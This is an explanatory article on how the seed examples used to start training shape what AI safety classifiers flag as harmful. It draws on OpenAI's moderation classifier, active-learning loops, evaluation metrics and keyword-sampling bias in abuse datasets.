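# How the choice of seed examples shapes what a safety classifier learns to call harmful

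## What a safety classifier is and why it needs seed examples

A safety classifier is a model that scores a piece of text or an image for one or more kinds of harm, such as hate, self-harm or graphic violence. Social media companies use these models to find posts that break their rules, and AI companies use them to check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. A guard model is a safety classifier that is built on a language model and checks an AI system's prompts and answers.

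Most safety classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Harmful content is rare in most places people look for it, so a random sample of text would contain too few harmful examples to train on. Builders instead start with a small seed set, which they gather by keyword search, borrow from academic datasets of toxic comments, or have another model write. They then improve the classifier through further rounds of labelling. How much the seed set still influences the finished classifier affects which harms it misses and which harmless sentences it flags.

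### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's moderation service, for example, takes text or an image from a developer and returns thirteen numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category in its taxonomy (the written list of harm categories and their boundaries). OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for developers gives the example of a frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for everything else. The service marks violence as present and graphic violence as absent, and it flags the image as a whole. To turn scores into marks, the service applies a threshold, a cut-off above which a score counts as harmful.

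OpenAI advises developers to treat the classifier's scores as signals for their own policy, which might mean filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer or acting against an account. It also warns that developers may have to recalibrate any rules that depend on the scores when the model is upgraded. In December 2025, Anthropic described a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and, when it flags one, triggers a banner with helplines. Showing someone an unneeded banner does much less harm than wrongly closing their account, so developers could sensibly set different thresholds for the two uses, even if the scores were identical.

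Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful messages but also raises more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a classifier checks 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 120 | 99,780 | 99,900 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 120 of 99,900, or about 0.12%. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.53 here. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99.86%, which is lower than the 99.9% that a program would reach by never flagging anything.

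Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. If harmful messages were ten times rarer and the classifier kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag 8 harmful messages and still about 120 harmless ones, and precision would drop to 6%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show the same effect with twenty items. When the positives fall from ten to five, precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33, while recall stays at 0.6 and the false positive rate at 0.4. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence, and it doesn't measure what the system missed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, and presents these figures only as a measure of over-enforcement.

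Each of these measures except prevalence describes a classifier at a single threshold. To judge a classifier across thresholds, researchers plot precision against recall at each one and take the area under the curve (AUPRC), which ranges from 0 to 1. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that a classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so the baseline depends on how many of the items are harmful. If half of them are, an AUPRC of 0.3 is worse than guessing, but if one in a thousand is, the same score is 300 times the baseline.

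Many people treat AUPRC as the natural measure for rare classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They compare it with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate (FPR). Let t run over the scores of the harmful items, and let E stand for the average over them. Then:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

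AUPRC = 1 − (share of harmless items) × E[FPR(t) ÷ (share of all items scoring above t)]

Few items score above a high t, so the division at the end makes errors near the top of the ranking count much more in AUPRC than errors further down. If harm is common in one kind of text and rare in another, the common kind tends to fill the top of the ranking, and improvements there raise AUPRC most. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%. Repeatedly choosing the change that most raised AUPRC favoured the 5% group and, in the more realistic of their two main procedures, made performance on the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the pattern appeared where the groups' rates differed a lot, and the results were mixed where they did not. None of these datasets concerns harmful text, but a builder who chooses between two versions of a safety classifier by AUPRC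 alone may likewise choose the one that does worse where harm is rarest.

### Why random labelling fails for rare harms

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* why OpenAI could not rely on labelling a random sample to get training data for an earlier moderation classifier. Among the user prompts they sampled, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At those rates, ten thousand random prompts would yield about four examples of self-harm and about two of threatening hate on average, and roughly one sample of that size in five or six would contain no threatening hate. To collect a thousand examples of each, labellers would have to read about 2.5 million prompts for self-harm and nearly six million for threatening hate.

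These figures are rough and predate ChatGPT. In a separate random sample, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.09% of items and threatening hate in 0.03%, about double the earlier rates. Such variation is expected when each percentage rests on a handful of cases. More recently, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The old and new numbers don't show a trend because the definitions differ, but they are of the same order of magnitude. At a rate of 0.01%, a builder who samples ten thousand messages can expect about one example.

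Random labelling can supply enough examples of some harms to start with. Sexual content made up 1.49% of the random items that Markov and colleagues labelled, or about 150 in ten thousand, which is enough for a builder to begin. A classifier may therefore have plenty of examples in one category and almost none in another. The stage at which a builder has few or no labelled examples of a harm is called the cold start. It is still a problem for current guard models. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), on a compact guard model from NVIDIA, describes a training mixture that uses synthetic examples to fill the gaps in rare harm categories.

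A random test set also contains few examples of rare harms. If it has only four examples of self-harm, each one changes the measured recall by 25 percentage points, so the builder can hardly tell a good classifier from a mediocre one.

The builder therefore has to search for harmful examples to form the seed set. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) describes the dilemma this creates. Any search that selects items by their visible features over-represents harmful examples with those features. Only random sampling avoids this bias, but it is impractical because harmful examples are so rare. The builder cannot correct the bias directly, because anyone who knew which kinds of harmful examples were missing would search for them.

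### The training loop

A seed set is usually far too small to produce a good classifier by itself. It is there to start a loop:

1. The builder assembles a seed set and labels it.
2. A first model trains on those labels.
3. That model scores a large pool of unlabelled items, and a selection rule picks a batch from the pool.
4. People label the batch according to the taxonomy.
5. The builder adds the batch to the labelled set, retrains the model and goes back to step 3, stopping when the money runs out or the classifier is good enough.

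In active learning, the current model helps choose the next batch of examples to label. Silcock and Löwe write this loop as Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ ∪ Qₜ₊₁, where L₀ is the seed set and Qₜ₊₁ is the batch chosen in round t. A budget of B labels in batches of b lasts for B ÷ b rounds. Suppose the seed set holds 100 items and the builder can add 1,000 more labels in batches of 100. After ten rounds the seed items are only about 9% of the training data, but they have also influenced which other items were labelled, because a model trained only on the seed set helped choose the first batch, a model trained on the seed set and that batch helped choose the second, and so on. The seed set therefore affects the classifier directly through training and indirectly through selection, and the indirect influence does not shrink in any obvious proportion to the seed set's share of the data.

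The selection rule therefore matters a good deal. Random sampling ignores the scores, so the labelled data reflects real traffic but includes hardly any rare harm. Top-score selection takes the items that the current model rates most likely to be harmful. Uncertainty sampling takes the items whose scores are closest to the decision boundary, typically 0.5, because labelling the least certain cases is expected to improve the model most. Builders can combine these rules, as OpenAI did in the pipeline that Markov and colleagues describe.

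*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) introduced uncertainty sampling and tested it against the alternatives on about 319,000 newswire headlines. The ten topics tested each covered between 0.07% and 0.49% of the headlines. Each run started with three examples of the topic, and the current model then chose four headlines at a time for 249 rounds. On headlines about Burma, uncertainty sampling ended with an average F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.20 for top-score selection, which Lewis and Gale called "relevance sampling". On bonds the gap was much smaller, 0.64 against 0.54. Random sampling often needed more than 100,000 labels to match uncertainty sampling with fewer than 1,000. Lewis and Gale criticized top-score selection because it tends to pick redundant examples and works less well as the classifier improves.

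Those numbers are limited evidence, because the classifier was a simple word-based model and the topics were news subjects, which are easier to define than hate. Later results are also less favorable to active learning. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, cite several studies in which it failed to beat random sampling. They also point out that researchers usually take a dataset that already has labels, pretend that it has none, and draw the seed set evenly or proportionately from each class. Someone building a real classifier from scratch cannot do this, because nobody yet knows which items are in which class, so these experiments skip the step at which a seed set acquires its bias.

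### Three routes of influence, and what counts as lock-in

The examples in a seed set can shape the finished classifier. If every hateful example targets Muslims, the first model is trained on no hate aimed at Jews or Hindus, and whether it detects any depends on luck and on what the underlying language model already represents. Hate aimed at each of these religious groups is a subgroup, meaning a recognisable part of the harmful class.

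Labelling rules affect what a classifier learns separately from the choice of examples, because the same examples can be labelled differently under different rules. Under OpenAI's current taxonomy, hateful content about chess players counts as harassment, not hate, because chess players are not a protected group. Another taxonomy could draw that line elsewhere. Markov and colleagues found that when instructions are vague, labellers rely on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels give the model conflicting examples. More data does not fix a badly drawn boundary if the people who label the later batches apply the same one.

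Finally, a classifier can learn to treat harmless features as signs of harm because they happen to accompany it in the seed set. Markov and colleagues noticed that their model could rate the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate. They thought this might be because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. Those labels may all have been correct, but the proportion of hateful examples was too high. The remedy is to add more harmless sentences containing the phrase, which neither stricter labelling nor a wider search for hate would supply.

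Lock-in happens when a seed set's gaps or errors persist through later rounds of labelling and training. It is easy to confuse with a slow start, which mostly means spending more time and labels. Lewis and Gale saw slow starts when they repeated each run with ten different sets of three starting examples. When a set represented its topic badly, there was "a considerable delay" before uncertainty sampling began to find more examples. The search did get going, but the quality of the final classifiers still varied somewhat from run to run, partly because of their starting examples.

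A lasting gap is worse. Silcock and Löwe describe how one could arise: the first model gives low scores to kinds of harm missing from its training data, a selection rule that relies on those scores never picks them, and later models "inherit the same bias". In *AnchorAL*, Lesci and Vlachos (2024) use the term path dependence for a loop that keeps refining its first decision boundary and does not explore the rest of the pool. They note that the labelling budget can run out before the loop finds a new cluster of rare examples. Whether a gap lasts therefore depends partly on the budget, since a gap that would close after 50,000 labels is permanent for a team that can pay for only 5,000.

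Telling a delay from lock-in requires running the same loop from different seed sets and tracking recall on each subgroup as labels accumulate. Overall recall can hide a failure on one subgroup. If 90% of the hate in a body of text targets one group and 10% targets another, a classifier that finds 90% of the hate against the first group and none against the second has an overall recall of 81%. A classifier that finds 81% of the hate against each group has the same overall recall.

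## A worked case: OpenAI's moderation classifier

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier is the best-documented public example of a safety classifier developed from a seed set. Markov and colleagues describe its data, selection rules and several of its mistakes in enough detail to trace some of those mistakes to particular examples. The classifier was a small GPT model with its last layer replaced by eight separate outputs. Five covered broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three covered severe forms of these (sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence).

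### Where the first examples came from

OpenAI took some of its first examples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had its annotators label them using its own taxonomy. It took others, already labelled, from academic datasets, including about half of the training data Jigsaw, a Google unit, released for a 2018 competition on toxic comments. OpenAI had trouble finding any public dataset for self-harm and graphic violence, so it had its language model GPT-3 write examples.

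Markov and colleagues do not say how OpenAI selected the web text. The documentation for the test data released with their work, OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), defines the eight categories and explains how to read the file, but does not give a selection rule either. The launch announcement by Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *New and improved content moderation tooling*, mentions only "Common Crawl data labeled within these categories". OpenAI presumably searched for harmful pages instead of sampling at random, but a keyword search, a list of suspect websites and an existing classifier would each have found different harmful text. Without knowing which method OpenAI used, outsiders can't work out what this part of the seed set was missing.

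The GPT-3 examples are better documented. People wrote a prompt template with slots that a program filled at random. A self-harm prompt could specify the type of self-harm, the narrator, the narrator's age, when the act happened, the kind of text (a forum post, for instance) and how good the spelling should be. It could also require an unrelated word such as "camera" and forbid the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would not just learn to look for that phrase. OpenAI labelled the resulting texts and used them to train both the first model and the annotators. The variety in this seed data therefore depended largely on which slots and fillers the template's designers had thought of.

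The academic examples didn't look much like the text the classifier would have to judge. They often came from Twitter or Wikipedia, and their labels followed other taxonomies. OpenAI's production traffic (the text that developers and their users sent through its models) was usually much longer and often contained prompts with worked examples. Although the finished classifier had trained on Jigsaw data, it scored lower than Perspective, Jigsaw's own classifier, on Jigsaw's "toxic" label, with an AUPRC of 0.930 against 0.977. On hate in OpenAI's own test set, it scored higher than Perspective, with 0.797 against 0.691. The first comparison is only approximate because OpenAI's taxonomy has no exact equivalent of "toxic", but each classifier did better on labels close to those its builders had used.

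### Choosing and checking the later labels

Once OpenAI had a first model, it used the model to score a large random sample of production traffic and then chose items for labelling in three ways. It picked some at random, some from those that scored above a threshold in one of the categories (a form of top-score selection), and the rest by uncertainty sampling. To make the combined batch more varied, OpenAI then reweighted it by certain metadata, in proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Under such a rule, a source with a hundred times as many samples as another gets only ten times the weight. Markov and colleagues do not say which metadata they used or how large the random share was.

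The random share helps counter lock-in because it is the only part of the batch that does not depend on what the current model already detects. It works slowly, though, because only three or four in 2,000 random production items (0.17%) were hate.

OpenAI also checked its annotators' work. For each category, auditors examined ten items that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model rated more than 50% likely to be harmful. The first ten show where annotators were too strict, and the second ten give an estimate of what they missed. Measuring how often annotators and auditors agree would be as uninformative for rare harms as measuring accuracy. The audit is a sensible use of the auditors' time, but like top-score selection, it can miss harms to which the model gives low scores. If annotators also wrongly pass that kind of harm, neither group of ten will contain it.

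A second check has a similar weakness. OpenAI periodically split its training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half, flagging items where the model disagreed with the existing label. Auditors checked a random sample of the flagged items, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. This method is good at catching stray mistakes but much worse at catching one that annotators make consistently, because both models learn the mistake and agree with the wrong label.

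### Three rounds from 6,000 examples

To measure how much its selection rules helped, OpenAI ran the loop twice, once with the three-part mix and once with random sampling alone. The procedure began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production items, annotators labelled about 2,000 of them, and OpenAI added those to the training set. OpenAI measured each model's AUPRC on about 5,500 held-out production items.

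About 40% of the items that the mix of rules selected were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Depending on the category, the mix yielded from 10 times as many examples (sexual content involving minors) to 22 times as many (threatening hate). At the rates OpenAI found, 6,000 newly labeled items would include about 111 examples of self-harm instead of 5, and about 40 of threatening hate instead of 2. AUPRC improved more with the mix than with random sampling in every category, and Markov and colleagues report an improvement of up to tenfold for rare categories.

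Three rounds of 2,000 labels brought the total from 6,000 to 12,000, so the seed set was still half the data at the end. In the procedure Markov and colleagues describe, the third model is trained before the third batch arrives, so the seed makes up 6,000 of its 10,000 training examples, or 60%. Running the loop for longer would dilute the seed much further. The experiment therefore covers only the early part of the process, when the seed's direct influence is strongest.

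The comparison can't show how much the choice of seed mattered, because every run began from the same kind of public data and only the selection rule varied. OpenAI doesn't report restarting the loop from other seeds, such as keyword hits or GPT-3 text alone, to see whether the resulting classifiers converged. The published counts are also totals for whole categories. The mix of rules found 18 times as much hate as random sampling, but the totals don't show whether that hate was spread across many targets or concentrated on those the public datasets already covered. A wide spread would count against lock-in, while concentration would be a symptom of it.

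### What each kind of data added

A second experiment used far more data. OpenAI trained one model on about 90,000 public examples, another on the same examples plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of that plus 60,000 labelled production items. It then tested all three on production traffic. The AUPRC scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Category | Public data only | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 production |
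|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The model trained only on public data was passable at detecting sexual content and almost useless at detecting self-harm. Adding synthetic examples helped most with hate and with sexual content involving minors, but it hardly changed detection of self-harm and made detection of graphic violence worse. Adding production examples improved every category and raised the self-harm score from 0.086 to 0.621. The third model's training set still contained 159,000 public and synthetic examples, compared with 60,000 production ones. A classifier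 can evidently improve on its early performance even when the seed set remains most of its training data.

This is good evidence against the crudest version of lock-in, in which a classifier that starts from unsuitable data stays bad, but weaker evidence against subtler versions. OpenAI presumably found many of the 60,000 production items with the help of earlier models, so the seed may still have influenced the classifier indirectly. The test set may also contain few examples of some categories. Markov and colleagues do not say how OpenAI chose its 5,500 items, but if it drew them at random, only about five would involve self-harm.

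The order in which OpenAI added the data also limits what one can conclude. It did not train a model on the 60,000 production items alone, so the table doesn't show whether the public examples were still helping by the end. Markov and colleagues suspect they might not have been. They advise using academic data to build a "noisy cold start dataset" but warn that this data may hurt performance once a builder has enough properly labelled examples. They give no figures for this, but if they are right, builders should consider deleting part of the seed set instead of waiting for new labels to outweigh it.

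OpenAI also tried training on machine-written text. It generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones and took each label from the prompt, without having anyone read the result. A text counted as harmful if the prompt had asked for harmful text or contained only harmful examples. Adding this material made the classifier worse. Earlier researchers had reported gains from the same technique, and Markov and colleagues suspect that it helped in those experiments because they had only a handful of real labels, while OpenAI already had a large, clean dataset. Smaller batches helped when a rare subcategory still had few examples after several rounds. OpenAI showed GPT-3 some of the harmful examples it already had, asked for more, and sent the results to annotators. It also inspected them by hand to avoid amplifying bias, which is a risk when new examples are modelled on the ones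 a builder has already found.

### Making public and production text look alike

Early in the project, OpenAI had labelled public text and plenty of production text, but none of the production text was labelled. It tried domain adversarial training, which uses the unlabelled production text to help the classifier apply what it learns from public text to production text.

The classifier has two parts. A feature extractor, f_z, turns a text x into a list of numbers, and a classification head, f_c, turns those numbers into scores for each harm. The technique adds a third part, a critic f_d, which gives each text a single number. The critic's training pushes it to give public and production texts numbers that differ as much as possible on average. With E standing for an average, the gap is:

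L_d = | E over public texts of f_d(f_z(x)) − E over production texts of f_d(f_z(x)) |

The feature extractor's training pushes the other way, towards features from which the critic cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. If L_c is the ordinary classification error, the whole procedure solves:

minimise over f_z and f_c: L_c + λ × (maximum over f_d of L_d)

OpenAI set the weight λ to 0.01. It kept the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01 because the mathematics requires that the critic's output not change too abruptly. In principle, this setup discourages the classifier from relying on features found only in tweets or only in prompts, and pushes it towards signs of harm found in both.

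With public data alone, the technique raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281 and for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.453. Averaged over the eight categories, the gain was about 0.15. It shrank to about 0.08 once the training data included the synthetic examples and to about 0.02 once it included labelled production items. With the production items included, the gain for self-harm was only 0.011.

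The main reason is that the technique is a substitute for labelled production text, so it adds little when that text is available. Forcing the features to match can also remove differences between the two kinds of text that may be useful for judging harm. Hate scores fell from 0.551 to 0.476 when OpenAI applied the technique to the mixture of public and synthetic data, and from 0.843 to 0.818 with production data included. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model failed to find features that worked very well for both kinds of text. The early gains are still relevant to the choice of seed examples. OpenAI got them without labelling any more examples, so the seed data held more usable information about self-harm than the first model had extracted.

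### Where the false alarms came from

AUPRC does not measure which features a classifier relies on, so OpenAI looked for them directly. One method, input reduction, deletes words or word fragments from a text one at a time for as long as the harm score stays at 0.8 or above. What remains is roughly the part the model needs to classify the text as harmful. On average, this cut the training examples from 722 characters to about 16. Markov and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, and concluded that the model was usually picking up the right features.

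That estimate deserves some caution because they reached it by comparing the fragments with keyword lists and other companies' classifiers. If those tools also treat an innocent word as a sign of hate, the check misses the mistake. In the other 3%, they found that full stops raised the score, that some fragments were long enough to suggest the model had memorised whole examples, and that the model coped badly with words spelled out letter by letter.

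OpenAI's paper traces several false alarms to the training data, with varying confidence. Testers OpenAI had asked to probe the model found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples came from academic datasets made up entirely of short tweets. Hashtags are common on Twitter and much rarer elsewhere, so in the combined data a "#" would have been a fair predictor of hate. This could happen without any annotation mistakes, simply from combining a hate-heavy collection of tweets with other text.

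All 21 training examples containing "all immigrants", 17 of them hateful, came from HateCheck, a set of short, hand-crafted sentences for testing hate speech detectors. Its harmless sentences are deliberately tricky, such as a warning that anyone who threatens to kill all immigrants will go to jail. Markov and colleagues themselves say that hand-crafted data of this kind is better suited to evaluation than to training.

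Earlier versions of the classifier also rated "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and the word "black" raised scores for both hate and violence. Markov and colleagues attribute the problem to bias in the training data but do not identify a particular dataset as the source.

### The templates OpenAI used as a repair

OpenAI responded by writing sentence templates that tended to set off the classifier, such as "[subject] is selfish". It labeled a sentence hateful when the subject was a real group, such as "Latino", and safe when the subject was an object, such as "black blanket". OpenAI also changed the mix of text types in the training data, which addresses the "#" problem more directly.

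Adding the 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, as the table shows. Markov and colleagues think the improvement came from the contrast between subjects, because neither an insult nor the name of a group was enough to make a sentence hateful, so the model had to learn the combination. The templates they describe support only part of that explanation. "Black blanket is selfish" does show the model that "selfish" and "black" can be harmless. But every templated sentence that names a real group is labeled hateful. To learn that "Latino" is harmless by itself, the model needs harmless sentences about Latinos, which would have to come from elsewhere in the data.

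The improvement in AUPRC also does not measure how much bias the templates removed. AUPRC rises whenever the ranking of hateful and harmless texts improves overall, even if the model still flags harmless sentences about a particular group. Markov and colleagues write that they "could not fully eliminate the issue", and that the model may still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to texts containing "her". They do not report false positive rates before and after the repair, so its effect on such sentences is unknown.

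### OpenAI's later moderation models

OpenAI released its current general moderation model for developers in September 2024. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a classifier that is built on GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text, and covers new categories for advice on committing illegal acts. In OpenAI's test of 40 languages, it scored 42% better than its predecessor and improved in nearly all of them. In 2022, only about 5% of the training examples were in a language other than English. Either a stronger underlying model or better training data could account for much of the improvement, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison that would separate their effects.

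OpenAI seems to gather examples in much the same way as it did in 2022. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a loop that combines production data, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic examples, and refers readers to the 2022 work for details. It reports an AUPRC of 0.790 for hate, close to the 2022 model's 0.797, while harassment rose from 0.619 to 0.832 and violence from 0.737 to 0.875. These comparisons are rough because OpenAI has broadened its definition of violence and must have changed or extended the test. It cites the dataset it released in 2022 as its test data, but also gives scores for categories that have no labels in that dataset.

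OpenAI repeats its 2022 warning about bias, describes the same templates and quotes the same improvement in AUPRC, which it attributes to an earlier version of the model. It does not report how often the current model flags harmless sentences about particular groups, although outside researchers tested the service on dialect in 2026.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that take a written policy together with the text and reason about whether the policy covers it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from examples that people labelled under it. With the new models, a developer can change the rules without collecting a new seed set. OpenAI still used human examples to train its internal version, Safety Reasoner, which it rewarded for matching experts' judgements.

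Both of these models reach an F1 of 82.9% on the 2022 test set, against 79.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better. The reasoning models are also too slow and expensive to run on everything. For self-harm and biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers like those in its moderation service, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they flag. If a kind of self-harm was missing from the small classifiers' training data and they give it low scores, it will not reach Safety Reasoner, however well the policy is written. OpenAI tunes the small classifiers for high recall, which makes such misses less likely.

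The clearest published evidence that an OpenAI classifier misses more harm in one subgroup than in others concerns images. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a description of a model's data and performance, for a separate classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. OpenAI trained and tested it on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

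A shortage of such images in the training data could produce this gap, but the recall figures don't establish the cause, and Rodriguez and colleagues call on OpenAI to investigate it. They also expect a classifier trained on a different collection, such as the British police's database of abuse images, to perform differently. Testing this would require comparing classifiers that started from different examples, but the developers of the other classifiers in this field have not published model cards.

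## How keywords and other search rules decide which examples are seen

OpenAI did not say how it picked the web text for its first moderation classifier. Academic researchers usually publish their search rules, so others can check how the rules affected the data. The most common rule is to search for words on a list. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that most work in the field still takes its text from Twitter by searching for negative words.

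### The selection formula

Let p(x) be the share of item x in all the text a builder could search, and s(x) the probability that the search rule selects it. The seed set then follows the distribution

q(x) = s(x) × p(x) ÷ (sum of s × p over all items)

A random sample has the same s for every item, so q equals p. A word list has s above zero for items that contain a listed word and s = 0 for the rest, so the rest never appear, however many items the builder labels. If s is small but known, the builder can compensate by weighting each selected item by 1/s(x), much as pollsters do with groups that seldom answer. Weighting cannot correct for items with s(x) = 0, because the sample contains none of them.

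Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are abusive. Of these, 600 are explicit, meaning they use an abusive word such as a slur, and 400 are implicit, meaning they convey abuse through a stereotype or sarcasm. A builder searches the posts using a list of slurs and the names of a few groups.

| | Posts | Share the list matches | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit abuse | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| Implicit abuse | 400 | 5% | 20 |
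| Harmless | 99,000 | 2% | 1,980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2.54% | 2,540 |

Abusive posts make up 22% of the matches, compared with 1% of all posts, but the implicit share of the abuse falls from 40% to less than 4%. A thousand labelled matches would still include about eight implicit examples, twice as many as a thousand random posts, but all eight would contain a listed word. The search cannot find the 380 implicit posts that contain no listed word. A test set built from the same list would not reveal this omission. A classifier that caught every abusive match and nothing else would have a recall of 100% on that test set and 56% on the whole collection.

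Real keyword lists can miss far more than this one. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) searched Nigerian tweets for 89 hate-related words and the names of communities that are often attacked. They also had annotators label 30,000 random tweets, only 49 of which were hateful. Of those 49, 93.8% contained none of the seed keywords, compared with 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample. Although 49 tweets is a small sample, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

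### What each search rule over-collects and misses

Word lists collect too many harmless uses, such as jokes, quotations and reclaimed slurs. They cannot find misspellings, new coinages or abuse phrased in ordinary words. Common keywords can also crowd out rare ones. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) limited this by taking at most 20 YouTube comments per keyword.

A builder can instead choose forums or authors with a record of abuse. The Jigsaw data that OpenAI drew on, for example, combines a random sample of Wikipedia comments with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Selecting this way can find abuse that contains no listed keyword. But it over-represents the subjects and writing habits of the chosen people, and it cannot find abuse from anyone else.

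Searching by the scores of an existing classifier passes on that classifier's strengths and weaknesses. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from a single day, in twelve samples by language or country, and ranked each sample by the scores of the best public classifier. On average, 32% of the 50 top-scored tweets were offensive but not hateful, meaning they were rude without attacking anyone for belonging to a group. Among the hateful tweets outside the top 1%, political hate was over-represented in ten of the twelve samples and gender-based hate in seven. Political hate may have been missed because academic datasets contain relatively little of it. Some samples had very few hateful tweets (Kenya's had only 31), so the pattern across samples is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

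The remaining rule selects texts that are similar to known harmful examples. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings or uses have similar embeddings. The builder then takes the texts whose embeddings are closest to those of the known examples. This search can find texts with different spelling or wording, but it collects too much text on the same subjects as the examples and is unlikely to find a kind of harm that resembles none of them.

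### Topic and author bias in abuse datasets

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six widely used datasets, reducing each one's labels to abusive or not. Three came from what they call boosted random sampling, which starts with a random sample and adds posts that are likely to be abusive. The other three came from biased sampling, in which the dataset creators chose the topics or search words from the start. Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple text classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out parts of that dataset. They counted abuse as explicit if it contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. F1 here is the average, in percent, of the scores for the abusive and harmless classes.

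| Dataset | Source | Sampling | Abusive | Explicit share of abuse | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Jigsaw's competition) | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Various | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Various | Biased | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | Biased | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
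| Kumar | Facebook | Biased | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

The three datasets from biased sampling contain more implicit abuse than the others, the reverse of the invented example. The list in that example consisted mostly of slurs, while these datasets came from searches for subjects on which people tend to be abusive. So a search rule can raise or lower the share of implicit abuse, depending on what the builder searches for.

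Implicit abuse should be harder to detect, and F1 does fall with the explicit share, except on the Waseem dataset. Wiegand and colleagues looked for the reason by ranking words by their pointwise mutual information with abuse:

PMI(word, abuse) = log [ P(word and abuse) ÷ (P(word) × P(abuse)) ]

Words can be ranked by how much more often they turn up in abusive posts than chance would predict. In the Founta dataset, nearly all the top words were swear words and slurs. In the Waseem dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of its sexist tweets were about women as football commentators and it had few harmless tweets about sport to balance them.

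A classifier trained on the Waseem dataset flagged 70% of 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport as abusive, but manual inspection found that at most 5% were. The same kind of false signal had raised the classifier's score on the dataset itself. Removing 25 topic words that had no real connection with abuse lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 words that the dataset's creators had searched for lowered it to 76.3. The search words should have been neutral, since they were only used to collect posts for labelling, but "WomenAgainstFeminism" was correlated with abuse and "gamergate" with its absence.

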